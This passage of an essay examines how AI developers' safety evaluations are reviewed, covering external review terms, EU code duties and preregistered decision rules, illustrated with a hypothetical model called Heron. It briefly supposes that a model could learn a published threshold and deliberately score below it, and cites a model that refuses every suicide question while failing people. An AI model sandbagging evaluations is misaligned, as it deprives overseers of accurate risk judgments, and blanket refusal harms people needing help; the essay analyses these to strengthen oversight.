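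Anthropic's policy has fairly strong terms for a full external review. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. Anthropic redacts the report they receive only where the law or the company's legal rights require it. It asks for public comments within 30 days, and reviewers can publish anything except confidential information.

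These terms may not apply when they are most needed. Anthropic must arrange a full review only if it has both concluded that a model crosses the AI research threshold and heavily redacted the report. If it concludes that the model falls short, which is the judgment that most needs checking, the review is optional unless the Trust requests one. The Trust hadn't requested one for the August report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also approve a report before it goes to outside reviewers, so any objection reviewers raise will probably be to a conclusion already settled. Anthropic writes that it will try to work towards finishing external reviews before its board and the Trust consider the report. That would help, but the executives would still have decided first.

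Developers have more formal duties under the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025), a voluntary code that companies can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. For their most advanced models, they agree to:

- keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and results for at least ten years after a model goes on the market;
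- keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments;
- explain to the EU's AI Office why they consider a model's risks acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold;
- give the office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if it asks;
- record how and why they changed a safety framework or a model report, with a date and version number.

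Stating the conditions that would undermine a decision is close to having a decision rule, but the company can write them after it has seen the scores. The changelog would make Heron's April revision easier to trace. Five samples would help less, because if the AI Office received five of Heron's 200 answers at random, there would be only a 31% chance of seeing any of the 14 the analyst dropped. Most of this material goes to the office, while the public may get only a summary. The code doesn't specifically require companies to record analyses that staff tried and abandoned, though the office could argue that some of them were key decisions.

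Employee-like access would give reviewers a better chance of finding unreported analyses. A reviewer inside the company could read the logs of abandoned runs or ask the analyst what else she had tried. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed such access for outside evaluators on 30 November 2026, along with mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed third parties, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

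### Objections

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its prespecified evaluations with a general requirement to argue that a model was far enough from a threshold. It explained that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. Fixed tests can indeed stop being useful, since a test that every new model passes can't rule anything out.

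A registered plan only has to last for one evaluation. The team can choose its tests a week before the run, register them without involving the board, and include a backup set of questions in case the first set is too easy. A company that relies on a general argument instead can choose which evidence to emphasise after seeing all of it.

Time is a bigger obstacle to outside review than to planning. METR received Anthropic's supplementary material on 6 March 2026 and sent its finished reviews on 27 April, more than seven weeks later. Few developers would delay every release that long. Writing a plan takes much less time, especially if the team starts from the previous model's plan, and an outsider could compare a short plan with the results in a day or two.

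Companies also have some choice over their schedules. InfoCom reports that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next advanced model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights. Amodei has suggested a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies use a more capable model to help improve future ones. Reviewers could use some of that time, although the waiting period wouldn't necessarily delay a public release.

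Publishing a decision rule also lets the developer train against it. If the threshold is 55%, the developer can keep adjusting the model until it scores 54%. A model might also learn the threshold from its training data and deliberately score below it. The developer can reduce both risks by keeping the questions secret, stating how many versions of the model it will test, and having an outside body hold the rule in confidence until the test is over. Critics then can't object to a bad rule before the developer uses it. For the most dangerous capabilities, that drawback seems worth accepting, provided that the outside body includes people who would raise such objections.

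A company can also preregister a worthless test. In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020), Szollosi and colleagues argue that a statistical test is only as informative as the link between the theory and the statistical model, and that there is little reason to expect preregistration to improve that link. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) makes a similar point, that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports Anthropic's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. The model would do well on a test that counts refusals, but it would fail people who needed help. Preregistering the refusal rate would only commit a company to the wrong measure.

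Szollosi and colleagues are right that a good plan can't make up for a bad test. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests that readers of AI safety evaluations ask what the researchers measured and what claims that supports. A plan lets outsiders ask both questions before the company has a score to defend. They might have pointed out in February that 200 written questions are a poor guide to whether a novice could carry out laboratory work. Heron's safety group made that point in March, when it was also a convenient reason to discount a score of 62%.

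The last objection is that a company mustn't ignore urgent evidence just because it wasn't in the plan. If someone discovers during a test that Heron can guide a novice through a dangerous procedure, the company should act that day, and a sensible plan lets it. OpenAI restricted internal work with Astra when it couldn't rule out the Critical level, then did more tests before reaching a verdict.

New evidence that a model is safer than it looked should have to meet a stricter standard than new evidence that it is more dangerous. If Heron's company finds a grader bug that had raised the score, it should fix the bug and publish both scores, but keep the safeguards until Heron has also passed a fresh test under a registered plan. The stricter standard should apply only to what the company does in the meantime. The published score should still come from checking every answer in the same way.
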